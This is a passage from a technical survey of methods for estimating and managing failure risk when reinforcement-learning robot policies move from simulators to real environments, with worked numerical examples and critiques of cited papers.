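where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\eta$ sets the level of caution. At $\eta = 0$ all the weights are equal. Queeney and Benosman use 0.75, which gives weights of about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. Applied to the five simulators, the three approaches give:

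| How the agent combines the simulators | Crash rate it compares with the 10% limit |
|---|---|
| Average | 10% |
| RAMU's weights | 23% |
| Worst case | 50% |

RAMU applies these weights each time it updates its estimates of future reward and cost. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning against an adversary that can change each model's probability within limits. In the example, the adversary could raise the fifth simulator's probability from 20% to 46%, but it could not introduce a model whose original probability was zero.

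RAMU needs only one training environment. It creates the other models by stretching or shrinking each recorded change in the state by up to 20%. If a car moved forward by 1 m, for instance, the alternatives put it between 0.8 and 1.2 m ahead. This makes RAMU easy to use with an existing algorithm, but it also limits which simulator errors its models can cover. If the recorded car didn't move sideways, it doesn't in any of the alternatives either, because scaling zero gives zero. RAMU's models therefore also lack any sideways skid that the simulator leaves out.

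Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated control tasks, with five training runs each and a range of altered test environments. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and a policy counted as safe if it violated the constraint in at most 100 of them on average. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning:

| Method | Safe in tests | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
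| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with $\eta = 0.75$ | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from considering several models. Weighting them equally raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74%, and giving extra weight to the models with worse outcomes added another six points. Unlike RAMU, domain randomization requires the designer to choose which parameter to vary. It earned the most reward when the designer chose the right one, but was hardly safer than standard training when the designer chose the wrong one.

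Training against an adversary produced slightly safer agents than RAMU did. The adversary replaces some of the agent's actions with harmful ones, here with a probability of 5%. This matters little in a simulator but could damage a real robot during training. RAMU does not change how the agent collects its data.

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) directly compares a worst-case method with RAMU. On the tasks tested, the worst-case method's agents were safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, and earned only slightly less reward. But even the best method was unsafe in 13% of the test environments, although agents counted as safe if they violated the safety limits in up to a tenth of all steps.

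### A better simulator or a laboratory

Another way to handle errors that all the simulators share is to try the policy somewhere more realistic before failure can do serious harm. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, a 2023 method from Hsu and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning the policy in a high-fidelity simulator before deployment, according to As and colleagues. Tangri and Calliess say it also uses a learned shield. As and colleagues consider the intermediate simulator computationally demanding. Their own policies for the Go1 each took about an hour to train. In a simulator 100 times slower, the same training would take about four days, so it makes sense to learn the task in a fast simulator and use the slow one only at the end.

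A physical laboratory can include effects that nobody thought to simulate. For example, a robot walking there on a half-empty battery has weaker motors, even if its designer never considered voltage drop. The laboratory can also measure how far the simulators' predictions are from reality, which SPiDR has to guess. Suppose the predictions lie within 1 cm of one another, but the robot in the laboratory ends up 5 cm from all of them. The designer then knows that most of the error is common to all the simulators, and can add the missing effect to them or increase the penalty in those states.

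These measurements are useful only if the robot gets close to failure, so engineers may need padded floors, safety harnesses or spare parts. The laboratory is also a source environment, and it differs from the target in its own ways. A policy trained on a dry laboratory floor can still make errors on wet leaves, even if its model of the battery is now perfect.

A third option is to collect data from the target itself. *SafeAPT*, which Kaushik and colleagues published in 2022, starts with a collection of policies trained in simulation. According to As and colleagues, it then uses data from the real system to search cautiously for a safe and effective one. This addresses the actual target rather than a substitute, but the robot has to act there before anyone knows which policy is best.

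## Checking the estimate before relying on it

Before an agent relies on a risk estimate, engineers can check whether the target resembles the source environments, whether failures occur as often as the estimate predicts, and whether they have run enough trials to support the estimate. The order matters because a failure rate measured in the source environments means little if the target is unlike them.

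### Testing for unfamiliar dynamics

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) proposes UARL, a method that tests for unfamiliar dynamics using a few recordings from the target. A cautious default policy collects these recordings, so the new policy doesn't have to run there first. An ensemble of critics then evaluates the recorded states and actions, and strong disagreement among the critics counts as a warning. Unlike a safety critic, which estimates the probability of failure, these critics estimate future reward. UARL therefore measures how unfamiliar the target is, which is only indirect evidence of how dangerous it is.

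Because ordinary ensembles can agree about situations they have never met, Danesh and colleagues train their critics to be wrong just outside the current range. They collect one dataset from the simulator with its current settings, and another with a slightly wider range for one parameter, such as the robot's mass. On the first dataset, each critic learns in the usual way, by matching its output $Q_i$ to a target value $y_i$ (the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step). On the second, training adds the penalty

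$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(Q_i - y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

The penalty is 1 when the critic matches its target value. With the published setting of $\delta = 0.01$, it falls to about 0.01 once the critic is off by 0.03. The critics therefore tend to scatter on the wider data, but nothing in the penalty makes them err in different directions. The real robot used two critics, which could both be wrong by the same amount in the same direction and still agree.

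The threshold for a warning comes from 100 runs in familiar simulated conditions. Danesh and colleagues describe it once as the 5th percentile of the disagreement in those runs, and elsewhere as the edge of a 95% range. They must mean the edge of the range, because a threshold at the 5th percentile would flag 95% of familiar runs as unfamiliar. The threshold limits false alarms to about 5% of familiar runs, but it does not limit how often an unfamiliar target passes without a warning.

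If the disagreement is above the threshold, they widen the parameter's range, retrain the agent, recalculate the threshold and test again. If the target never passes, they advise stopping to reconsider either the randomization or the recordings.

### What the simulated tests measured

Danesh and colleagues tested UARL on five simulated bodies with five random seeds, varying mass, friction and starting-state noise one at a time. In plots of 100 runs per condition, UARL's critics separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions more consistently than the alternatives did. One of these, an ensemble called EDAC, separated them well after the first widening of Ant's mass range but rarely after the second. Ant's mass was an easy case because the first widening multiplied it by five, while each step for the half-cheetah added only 5% of the original mass.

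In another test, the friction under the half-cheetah changed abruptly at step 650 of an episode. Disagreement rose sharply only among the critics trained with UARL.

Danesh and colleagues also compare disagreement with the reward that Ant earned in the target. As the training range widened over three phases, disagreement fell and reward rose. They conclude that disagreement is a good proxy for performance after deployment. But the later policies also had more training, and on conditions closer to the target, which could explain both trends. A stronger test would compare many policies from the same phase and check whether those with more disagreement fail more often.

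### Wrong ranges for payload and friction

The real-robot test used ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints. Danesh and colleagues trained it in 4,096 parallel simulations, with an added mass that varied from -1 to 1 kg, and recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. The critics disagreed too much on these recordings, so the new policy failed the test, although it walked stably in simulation. After Danesh and colleagues widened the mass range to between -3 and 3 kg and trained the agent further, the critics' disagreement was below the new threshold on all ten recordings. The simulator's default range, from -5 to 5 kg, was wider than the test required. They adjusted the friction range in the same way, starting with a range of 1.5 to 2.0.

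The robot then walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, carrying 3 kg. It completed every trial without a failure or an overloaded motor. These trials support the policy that passed the test, but they do not show that the test was right to reject the earlier policy, because the paper reports no trial of that policy on the robot.

Danesh and colleagues describe three ways in which a wrong range can cause failures on hardware:

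| Error in the simulated range | What the robot learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payload too heavy | to hold its body too high | it tips over |
| Payload too light | to crouch close to the ground | its feet collide and its joints wear |
| Friction too high | to rely on grip that isn't there | it slips and falls |

They illustrate these failures but give no rates. Each policy walks well in its own simulator, so a test of simulated reward would not reveal the problem. A designer also can't simply exaggerate a parameter to be safe, because a robot trained with payloads that are too heavy falls over when the real payload is light.

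### Why agreeing critics can still be wrong

Danesh and colleagues split the average squared error of an ensemble into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \sigma^2 + (\mu - Q^\star)^2.$$

Suppose five critics estimate 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and the true value $Q^\star$ is 40. The estimates have a mean $\mu$ of 100 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of only 2, but their average squared error is $\sigma^2 + (\mu - Q^\star)^2 = 3{,}602$. A test based on disagreement would miss almost all of this error, because the critics share it. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that low disagreement doesn't prove the target is familiar, and that all the critics may converge on the same biased estimate.

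They also state that any change in the dynamics changes the correct values by at least a proportional amount, which would make every change detectable in principle. However, their proof treats an upper limit on the change in values as a lower one. The claim fails for a car that never brakes, which earns the same reward whether its brakes are strong or weak.

Another weakness is that the critics receive only one state and one action at a time. Suppose a cautious driver brakes at a quarter of full force for one second. The source car slows by 2 m/s and the target car, with brakes half as strong, by 1 m/s. A dynamics model would reveal the difference immediately, because it would predict the wrong next speed. But if the source data contain the same speeds and braking commands, nothing in the critics' inputs would make them disagree. UARL can detect weak brakes only if they lead the car into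 unfamiliar states.

A cautious recording, such as one of a robot walking slowly on a dry floor, provides evidence about the robot's payload but very little about how it would recover from a skid. The critics also learn to disagree only about the parameter whose range the designer widened, so training with varied payloads may not prepare them to detect ice. Danesh and colleagues list the method's reliance on representative recordings and on one parameter at a time among its limitations.

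### Comparing predicted and observed failures

The estimated probabilities can be wrong even in a familiar target environment. To test calibration, engineers group cases with similar estimates and compare each group's average estimate with the share of its cases that failed. Suppose a critic estimates a 10% risk for each of 200 attempts, and 31 fail. If the estimates were right, about 20 would fail, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 31 failures are strong evidence that the critic underestimates the risk.

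Low risk estimates are harder to test. Suppose the critic estimates a 1% risk of failure on each of 200 attempts, but the true risk is 2%. The expected number of failures is then four instead of two. Even if the estimate were right, about 14% of such tests would produce four or more failures, so the test could easily miss the error.

A cautious agent makes this harder. If it refuses every action with an estimated risk above 2%, engineers see no outcomes for those actions in the target environment. They can then test only the lowest estimates, which take the most trials to check. Held-out runs from the source environment don't solve the problem, because an estimate can be perfectly calibrated there and wrong in the target.

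### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set error bars for any model, however inaccurate. Suppose a model predicts stopping distances, and engineers hold out 99 stops from its training data. They calculate how far each stop exceeded its prediction. If the 95th smallest excess is 1 m, they add 1 m to every new prediction. The next stop then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the extended distance.

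The reasoning depends only on ranks. If the new stop comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the limit. With $n$ held-out cases and an error rate of $\alpha$, the limit is the excess with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 cases. Ten recordings, as in the ANYmal test, could support an error rate no lower than 1 in 11, about 9%.

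The 95% is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the stops are on wet roads, the extended distance could be long enough for every dry stop but only half of the wet ones, and the average would still be 95%.

The guarantee weakens when the target differs from the held-out cases. If the target's brakes were half as strong, an extra metre would be far too little at high speed. But if no event's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the source and the target, coverage can fall from 95% to no lower than 85%. Engineers cannot know how large this difference is without data from the target.

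Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for an alarm. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands. It combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. One reliably detects many failures, including those in which the robot behaves dangerously. The other can detect failures earlier because it doesn't depend on erratic behaviour. Each detector did well on some of six real-world tasks, but only the combination did well on nearly all of them. However, combining detectors can cause more false alarms. If each had a false alarm rate of 5%, the combination could have a rate of up to 10%.

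The held-out cases determine which error the guarantee covers. A threshold based on successful runs limits false alarms, but limiting missed failures requires held-out failures, which are scarcer. Ju and colleagues' critic had a higher miss rate on uneven ground, which suggests that a limit on missed failures may not hold when conditions change.

### Failure predictors on unseen tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a predictor can identify the type of failure once it has raised an alarm. This is harder than detecting that something is wrong, but it matters if a dropped object and a collision call for different responses. The following figures are the share of failures that the predictor identified correctly with its first guess, averaged over failure types. Each range covers three ways of labelling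 the training data:

| Test | Seen in training | Unseen | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by task | 28–39% | 19–26% | 14% |
| Split by skill | 25–40% | 17–27% | 14% |
| Real robot | 54–57% | 13–22% | 20% |

On unseen cases with the real robot, the predictor's first guess was wrong 78% to 87% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing. The labelling method that did best on familiar cases identified 57% of them, but only 16% of the unseen ones. As with the detectors in ActProbe, an engineer who chose a method by its results on familiar tasks would have picked one that did poorly on unseen ones.

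Calibrating such a predictor takes hardly any computation. The three procedures timed in the paper each took between 0.1 and 1.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the work is in collecting held-out cases that resemble the target.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

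$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 failure-free trials, the bound is about 1%. To support a bound of 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000:

| Upper bound to support | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The bound means that a robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe. If ANYmal walked once on each of its three surfaces, those trials alone support an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate.

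A good robot can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Engineers can allow some failures if they run more trials. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed to support a bound of 5% at a lower confidence level of 90%. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with 100.

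To save trials, GS and colleagues suggest starting with a few trials and continuing only while a pass still looks possible. But repeated checks give an unsafe policy more chances to pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of passing after 45 trials. If the evaluator checks again after 77 trials, allowing one failure, the total chance of passing rises to nearly 15%. A third check after 105 trials, allowing two failures, raises it to about 18%. An evaluator who checks several times has to plan the checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one.

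The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent samples of the conditions the robot will meet. Suppose a robot always falls on one floor in ten and never falls on the others, and engineers run 100 trials on each of three floors chosen at random. They have a 73% chance of choosing three safe floors. The 300 successes would then seem to support a failure rate below 1%, although the true rate across floors is 10%. More trials on the same three floors would not reveal the error.

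Engineers can use the same arithmetic to test a risk estimate directly, by counting failures only among the actions that the estimator approved. If 300 independent approved actions cause no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approved actions is about 1%. This bound again applies only to the conditions sampled.

### Certificates under randomized dynamics

CORE-RL evaluates policies whose internal workings the evaluator cannot inspect. The evaluator sends observations to a policy, receives its actions and counts an episode as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task or exceeds its cost budget. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each setting and calculated an upper bound on the failure rate at 90% confidence. A policy passed if this bound was at most 5%.

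Testing many settings gives a policy many chances to pass by luck. GS and colleagues therefore divided the 10% error allowance equally among the settings. With 12 settings, each gets about 0.8%.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach goals while the simulator varied its physical parameters, such as mass and friction, from one episode to the next. GS and colleagues combined four levels of this randomization with three levels of sensor noise, giving 12 settings. Of the four policies they tested, three failed in every setting. The fourth came from TRPO-Lagrangian, a training algorithm with a safety constraint, and passed in one:

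| Randomization level | Failures, no sensor noise | Upper bound | Failures, sensor noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.59% | 5.12% | 56.5% |
| 0.10 | 4.77% | 5.30% | 56.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.31% | 4.82% (pass) | 54.8% |
| 0.50 | 5.25% | 5.81% | 52.5% |

The policy passed at a level of 0.25 but failed at the two lower levels, where the dynamics varied less. This difference is probably due to chance. At a true failure rate of about 4.6%, the number of failures in 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of about 21, and the first three counts were 459, 477 and 431. A failed test doesn't prove that the true rate is above 5%. If GS and colleagues had tested only the setting without randomization, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

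Sensor noise had a far greater effect than randomized dynamics. Without randomization, a noise level of 0.05 raised the failure rate from about 5% to 56%. However, most of the additional failures were uncompleted tasks. The share of episodes that exceeded the cost budget rose from 3.1% to 11.3%. An evaluator concerned mainly with danger should look at this share as well as the combined failure rate.

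The result also depends on what counts as a violation. The policy was trained with a cost limit of 25, but the certificates in the table allow a cost of up to 100 per episode. In a separate test with small, bounded errors in the car's observations and actions, the average upper bound was about 5% with a limit of 100, 22% with a limit of 50, and 46% with a limit of 25.

A limit on expected cost, as in the constrained decision problem, needs another kind of bound, because one rare episode can have a very high cost. After 10,000 episodes for the car without noise or randomization, the measured average cost was 28.9, but the upper bound was still 43.9. The method allows for the largest possible cost in an episode, so the gap shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 episodes, the gap would be 150 instead of 15.

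Each certificate covers one policy in the conditions that the evaluator sampled. GS and colleagues trained each policy with a single random seed, so the results are weak evidence of what the same algorithm would produce with another seed. A bound under randomized dynamics is also an average over the simulated cars, so a group of them may fail far more often than the average. The bound doesn't apply to a real car with a fault that none of the simulated cars had. GS and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and say that the method still needs a trial in a real deployment.

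## Correcting the estimate while acting in the target

Once an agent acts in the target environment, it can compare its risk estimates with what happens. But the most informative outcomes are failures and near-failures. Suppose the agent refuses any action with an estimated risk above 10%. If it estimates 5% for an action whose true risk is 20%, it will take that action and discover the error by failing. If it estimates 12% for a harmless action, it will never take that action or get the evidence that would lower the estimate.

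Suppose a delivery robot has practised on simulated floors, the slipperiest of which let it brake at only 1 m/s². In a new building it must always be able to stop within half a metre, so it starts with a speed limit of 1 m/s. The real floor allows braking at 4 m/s², which would make 2 m/s safe. If the robot only ever brakes gently, it could drive for a year without learning this, because a gentle stop looks the same on the real floor as on the slipperiest simulated one.

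The robot can test the floor's grip by braking hard where a skid does no harm. For example, it can drive down an empty corridor at 0.5 m/s and try to brake at 4 m/s². If the tyres hold, it stops in about 3 cm. If the floor is as slippery as the worst simulated one, it slides about 12 cm and hits nothing. As more patches of floor pass the test, the robot can raise its speed limit. Other dangers are harder to test safely. A walking robot, for instance, has to stumble hard to learn how it recovers from a hard stumble.

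Slowing down is a natural response to an unfamiliar situation, but according to *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), learning algorithms do not develop this habit by themselves. They can also become too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to cross a small island without entering the water. Early penalties for falling in lowered its value estimates for every cell, including those far from the water, and it ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. An agent that also received its distance from the water explored more widely and learned to reach the goal. The paper's full method instead learns similar information from experience, by predicting how many steps remain before an unsafe state.

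Researchers have tried several compromises. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to deliberately overestimate the probability of failure, which protects the agent early on but makes it more likely to reject harmless actions. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits the average level of anticipated danger, so the agent can still enter some situations it considers risky. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) analyse a pessimistic agent that can hand control to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, while the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's.

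### Handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses a conservative policy, such as one trained in a simulator, in place of the mentor. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to the conservative policy. If the total reaches the budget, the conservative policy acts instead.

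Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2. The model predicts a further cost of 1, plus 2.5 to allow for its uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 5.5, so the conservative policy takes over. Later, data from similar states reduce the allowance to 1. The total is now 4, so the agent may go ahead under the same budget.

The agent practises in its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the conservative policy would have taken over. This encourages it to find routes that earn more reward without that policy taking over. It can try dangerous routes in the model without harm.

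The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a known limit on the sim-to-real gap and a conservative policy that is safe for any dynamics within that limit. If the real floor is slipperier than the limit allows, the conservative policy may be unsafe, and the agent may also switch to it too late.

### Mixing better policies with a safe one

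Ni and Kamgarpour prepare many policies in advance, so the agent only has to find out which one suits the target. In simulation, their algorithm samples tasks and keeps a smaller set such that almost every task is very close to one in the set. For each task in the set, it learns a near-optimal policy and records the reward and safety score that this policy should obtain. It also learns a single policy that is safe in all the tasks in the set. The safety score must stay at or above zero, and $\xi$ is the margin by which the safe policy's score exceeds zero.

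In the target, the agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward.
2. At the start of each episode, it chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise, and follows that policy to the end. At first, $\alpha$ is zero.
3. It compares the average reward and safety score with the predictions. If either differs by more than chance and known modelling errors can explain, it drops the candidate and starts again with the next one.
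4. If the predictions hold for long enough, it raises $\alpha$.

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the safety score per step lies between -1 and 1, so that the total lies between -10 and 10. The safe policy scores 1. If modelling errors are negligible, the first increase sets $\alpha$ to 1/21, or about 5%. Even a candidate that scored -10 would leave the average at $(20 \times 1 - 10)/21 = 0.48$, which is still safe. Each later increase multiplies the odds of using the candidate by 1.5, so after ten more increases $\alpha$ is 74%. (The published update rule omits a factor without which $\alpha$ would fall instead of rising.)

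The guarantee applies to the average over the two policies. In the example, about one episode in 21 could follow a very dangerous candidate from start to finish, and the algorithm would still count as safe. This may be acceptable if the harm is wear on a joint, but not if a single mistake sends the robot over a ledge. SOOPER can intervene during an episode, but its guarantee also concerns expected cost.

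### How much experience the guarantee needs

To find a safe policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, the algorithm needs a number of target samples on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\xi^2 \varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^5},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $C$ measures how varied the tasks are. It is the smallest number of tasks whose close neighbourhoods cover all but a small share $\delta$ of the distribution. The neighbourhoods have a radius of $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$, so a smaller safety margin makes $C$ larger as well as increasing the number of samples directly.

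For comparison, the best earlier model-based method that learns safely from scratch needs a number of samples proportional to $|S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Training beforehand therefore helps when the tasks are similar enough to keep $C$ small. If the tasks vary evenly along one factor, halving the radius doubles $C$. With ten such factors, halving the radius multiplies $C$ by 1,024, and Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training then offers little benefit.

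They also prove a matching lower bound. For some families of tasks that differ only in their dynamics, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples, even if it can sample any action in any state. A faster method would therefore need further assumptions about the tasks, such as that a few observations are enough to tell them apart.

The constants make the guarantee hard to use directly. With the same discount and a margin of 1, the proof requires the distance between the target and the nearest stored task to be at most 0.00065. Two deterministic tasks can be that close only if their dynamics are identical. If the agent plans a million episodes and $\delta$ is 0.001, it has to run the safe policy for about 71,000 episodes before it first tries a candidate. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

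The experiment was much simpler. An agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one. The best route was a short one between the unsafe cells when random moves were rare, and a longer one along the edge when they were more frequent. On ten test tasks, the algorithm lost about 50% less reward while learning than the best alternative. All the methods started from the same safe policy and stayed safe, so the experiment shows faster learning rather than greater safety. The safe policy was easy to find because a policy that is safe at the highest rate of random moves is safe at all lower rates.

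The designer needs a way to draw samples from the distribution of tasks, but not a formula for it. Ni and Kamgarpour leave targets from outside the distribution to future work. In the grid, the safe policy was designed for noise of up to 0.5. If the target's noise were 0.7, this policy could break the constraint in the first episodes, before the agent had tried any candidate. The comparison with predictions might then eliminate one candidate after another. An engineer could treat the elimination of every candidate as a sign that the target is outside the distribution, but by then the agent would have run many unsafe episodes.

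### A guide that takes over after a mistake

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy called the guide in a source task that has costs but no reward from the target task. The guide learns to move around as widely as it can while staying safe. Because it isn't trained for a particular goal, it can help with many later tasks. In the target, a second policy, the student, learns the task itself. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first cost and acts until the episode ends. The student also learns to imitate the guide, more strongly when its own behaviour is less safe.

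The guide needs a mapping from each target state to a source state. For example, it might keep the positions of the robot and the hazards but leave out the goal, which did not exist in the source. Two target states may map to the same source state only if every action has the same expected future cost in both. A mapping that leaves out speed would violate this condition, because it would give a car 20 m from a wall the same source state at 5 m/s as at 20 m/s.

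As written, the condition is too strict because it applies to every policy. If a policy heads for the goal, moving the goal behind a hazard changes the policy's expected cost, so even the mapping that leaves out the goal would fail the condition. The guide ignores the goal, so it is enough for its safety that the condition holds for policies that act only on the mapped state.

The two tasks must also have the same actions and the same dynamics wherever these affect safety, and the target's cost limit must be at least as high as the source's. Yang and colleagues prove that under these conditions a policy that is safe in the source is also safe in the target. A mapping can therefore remove irrelevant details, but it can't correct for a difference in dynamics such as weaker brakes. They acknowledge that the source may not provide useful safety information if the costs or the states the agent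 encounters change.

They tested the method in three simulated navigation environments, with ten training runs in each. Only this method and one that used an expert trained on the target task stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Fine-tuning a pretrained policy did not keep the agent safe. Caution also conflicted with learning. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student did not learn a safe, high-performing policy. The student eventually learned one when it collected all the data itself, but it exceeded the cost limit early in training.

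Because the guide takes over only after the first cost signal, the method suits tasks where the agent can tolerate a few unsafe steps. If the first cost signal comes from a fatal crash, the guide takes over too late.

### Tying a teacher's influence to the safety constraint

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for changing lanes on a motorway, but with an earlier warning. The cost rises when a car is less than 1.2 seconds behind or ahead of another. At 20 m/s, that is 24 m, and a gap of 18 m has a cost of 0.25. When the cost exceeds a threshold, a teacher policy from a simpler driving environment takes over for the rest of the episode, so it can respond to a close approach before a collision.

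The teacher also influences what the student learns. Training penalises each action by $-\log \pi^T(a \mid s)$ times a multiplier, where $\pi^T(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the teacher would choose action $a$ in state $s$. Before scaling, the penalty is 0.69 for an action with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. The multiplier rises when the student exceeds its cost limit and falls when the student is within it, so the teacher has less influence as the student becomes safer.

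The threshold for a takeover changes too, rising when the teacher has recently controlled less than a reference share of steps and falling when it has controlled more. A reference share of 5% worked best in the tests. But a higher threshold itself makes takeovers rarer, so the threshold could keep rising even if the student were no safer than before.

Following a teacher can also be harmful if its habits don't suit the target. To limit this, training gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to take. If the teacher had an 80% chance of braking and the student a 20% chance, an example of the teacher braking gets a weight of 0.25. In medium traffic, removing this weighting raised the crash rate from 1% to 5%. But the weight only measures disagreement, so an example also loses weight when the student is wrong and the teacher's braking would have prevented a crash.

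After training, Huang and colleagues compared the methods in simulated traffic and in traffic recorded on a US highway:

| Method | Crashes, medium simulated traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Speed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-regulated teacher | 1% | 9% | 21.9 m/s |
| Fine-tuned source policy | 3% | 10% | 19.2 m/s |
| Expert-guided training | 3% | 11% | 20.0 m/s |
| Constrained learning without a teacher (PPO) | 5% | 15% | 19.5 m/s |
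| Constrained learning without a teacher (SAC) | 8% | 39% | 20.8 m/s |

In the simulated traffic, the final student crashed in 1% of episodes, as did the teacher driving alone, but the student drove faster and earned much more reward.

In recorded traffic, the crash rate was nine times as high as in medium simulated traffic, and only one percentage point below the fine-tuned policy's. The rate may be higher in recorded traffic because the recorded cars follow fixed paths and cannot brake for the student. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the combined policy's reward can differ from the teacher's, but they do not claim that the policy satisfies the safety constraint.

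### Rebuilding failures in simulation

Once a failure has happened, engineers can recreate it where repeating it does little harm. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that handles objects on a table. A vision-language model analyses the recording of a failed attempt and identifies the earliest mistake and its likely cause. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies the conditions linked to the failure, such as the angle of a drawer. It trains the robot's policy on successful demonstrations adapted to these scenes, then uses reinforcement learning in the same scenes. Training also includes the original real data, so that the robot keeps its existing skills. After redeployment, any new failures start another round.

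On four real tasks, with 20 trials of each, success under the conditions that had caused failures rose from 26% to 90% after retraining. Extra human demonstrations raised it to 71%, and simulated training with broad randomization raised it to 78%. The original policy never completed the task with a drawer at an unfamiliar angle, while the retrained one succeeded in 85% of trials. On a bowl-stacking task, success rose from 30% to 80% after one round, 90% after two and 95% after three.

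The repair depends on finding the right cause. In a separate test, the model identified both the stage and the cause of the failure in 69 of 80 recordings on its first attempt, and in 74 within two attempts. The six it missed involved small camera shifts or changes in lighting. The rebuilt scenes are also imperfect. Across 24 versions of the policy, success in simulation correlated with success in reality at 0.76, so it accounted for only about 58% of the variation.

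F4R improves the policy and does not estimate risk, though the rebuilt failures could also be used to train a safety critic. Its main limitation is that it needs a failure to start from. A failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts has only a 2% chance of appearing in 20 trials. Yu and colleagues' robot could drop a bowl and try again, but a rover that drives off a cliff can't. Cameras may also miss a physical cause of failure, such as a worn joint, and the robot would then practise under the wrong conditions.

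### A sequence for first contact

These methods suggest a sequence for the first hours in a new environment. The delivery robot's operator, for example, starts with a limit of 1 m/s, which is safe in the worst source environment not yet ruled out. A recording at this speed also allows a first test for unfamiliar dynamics. The operator should check the fallback before relying on it. Stopping is usually safe for this robot, but a drone can't safely stop its motors in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

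The signals for stopping should be chosen in advance and be detectable before a collision. At 2 m/s, the robot relies on being able to brake at 4 m/s². If it brakes more weakly than that, it should return to 1 m/s. If its braking falls below 1 m/s², the floor is more slippery than any in the simulator, and no limit based on its source experience is reliable any more. The robot should then stop altogether and call for help.

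Before relaxing a limit, the operator needs evidence that could have shown the limit to be necessary. The arithmetic of failure-free trials applies here too. If 59 hard stops at low speed, on randomly chosen patches of floor, all reach 4 m/s², the operator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the floor allows such braking. Each stop takes only seconds and a skid does no harm, so this is much faster and safer than counting collisions. The result holds only while the floor stays the same, so the operator should restore the lower limit after someone mops it. The operator should also relax one limit at a time, so that the cause is easier to find if something goes wrong.

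After a failure, the robot should go back to its lowest limit while engineers reconstruct the event and retrain the policy. They also need to check that the new policy still handles situations the old one could handle.

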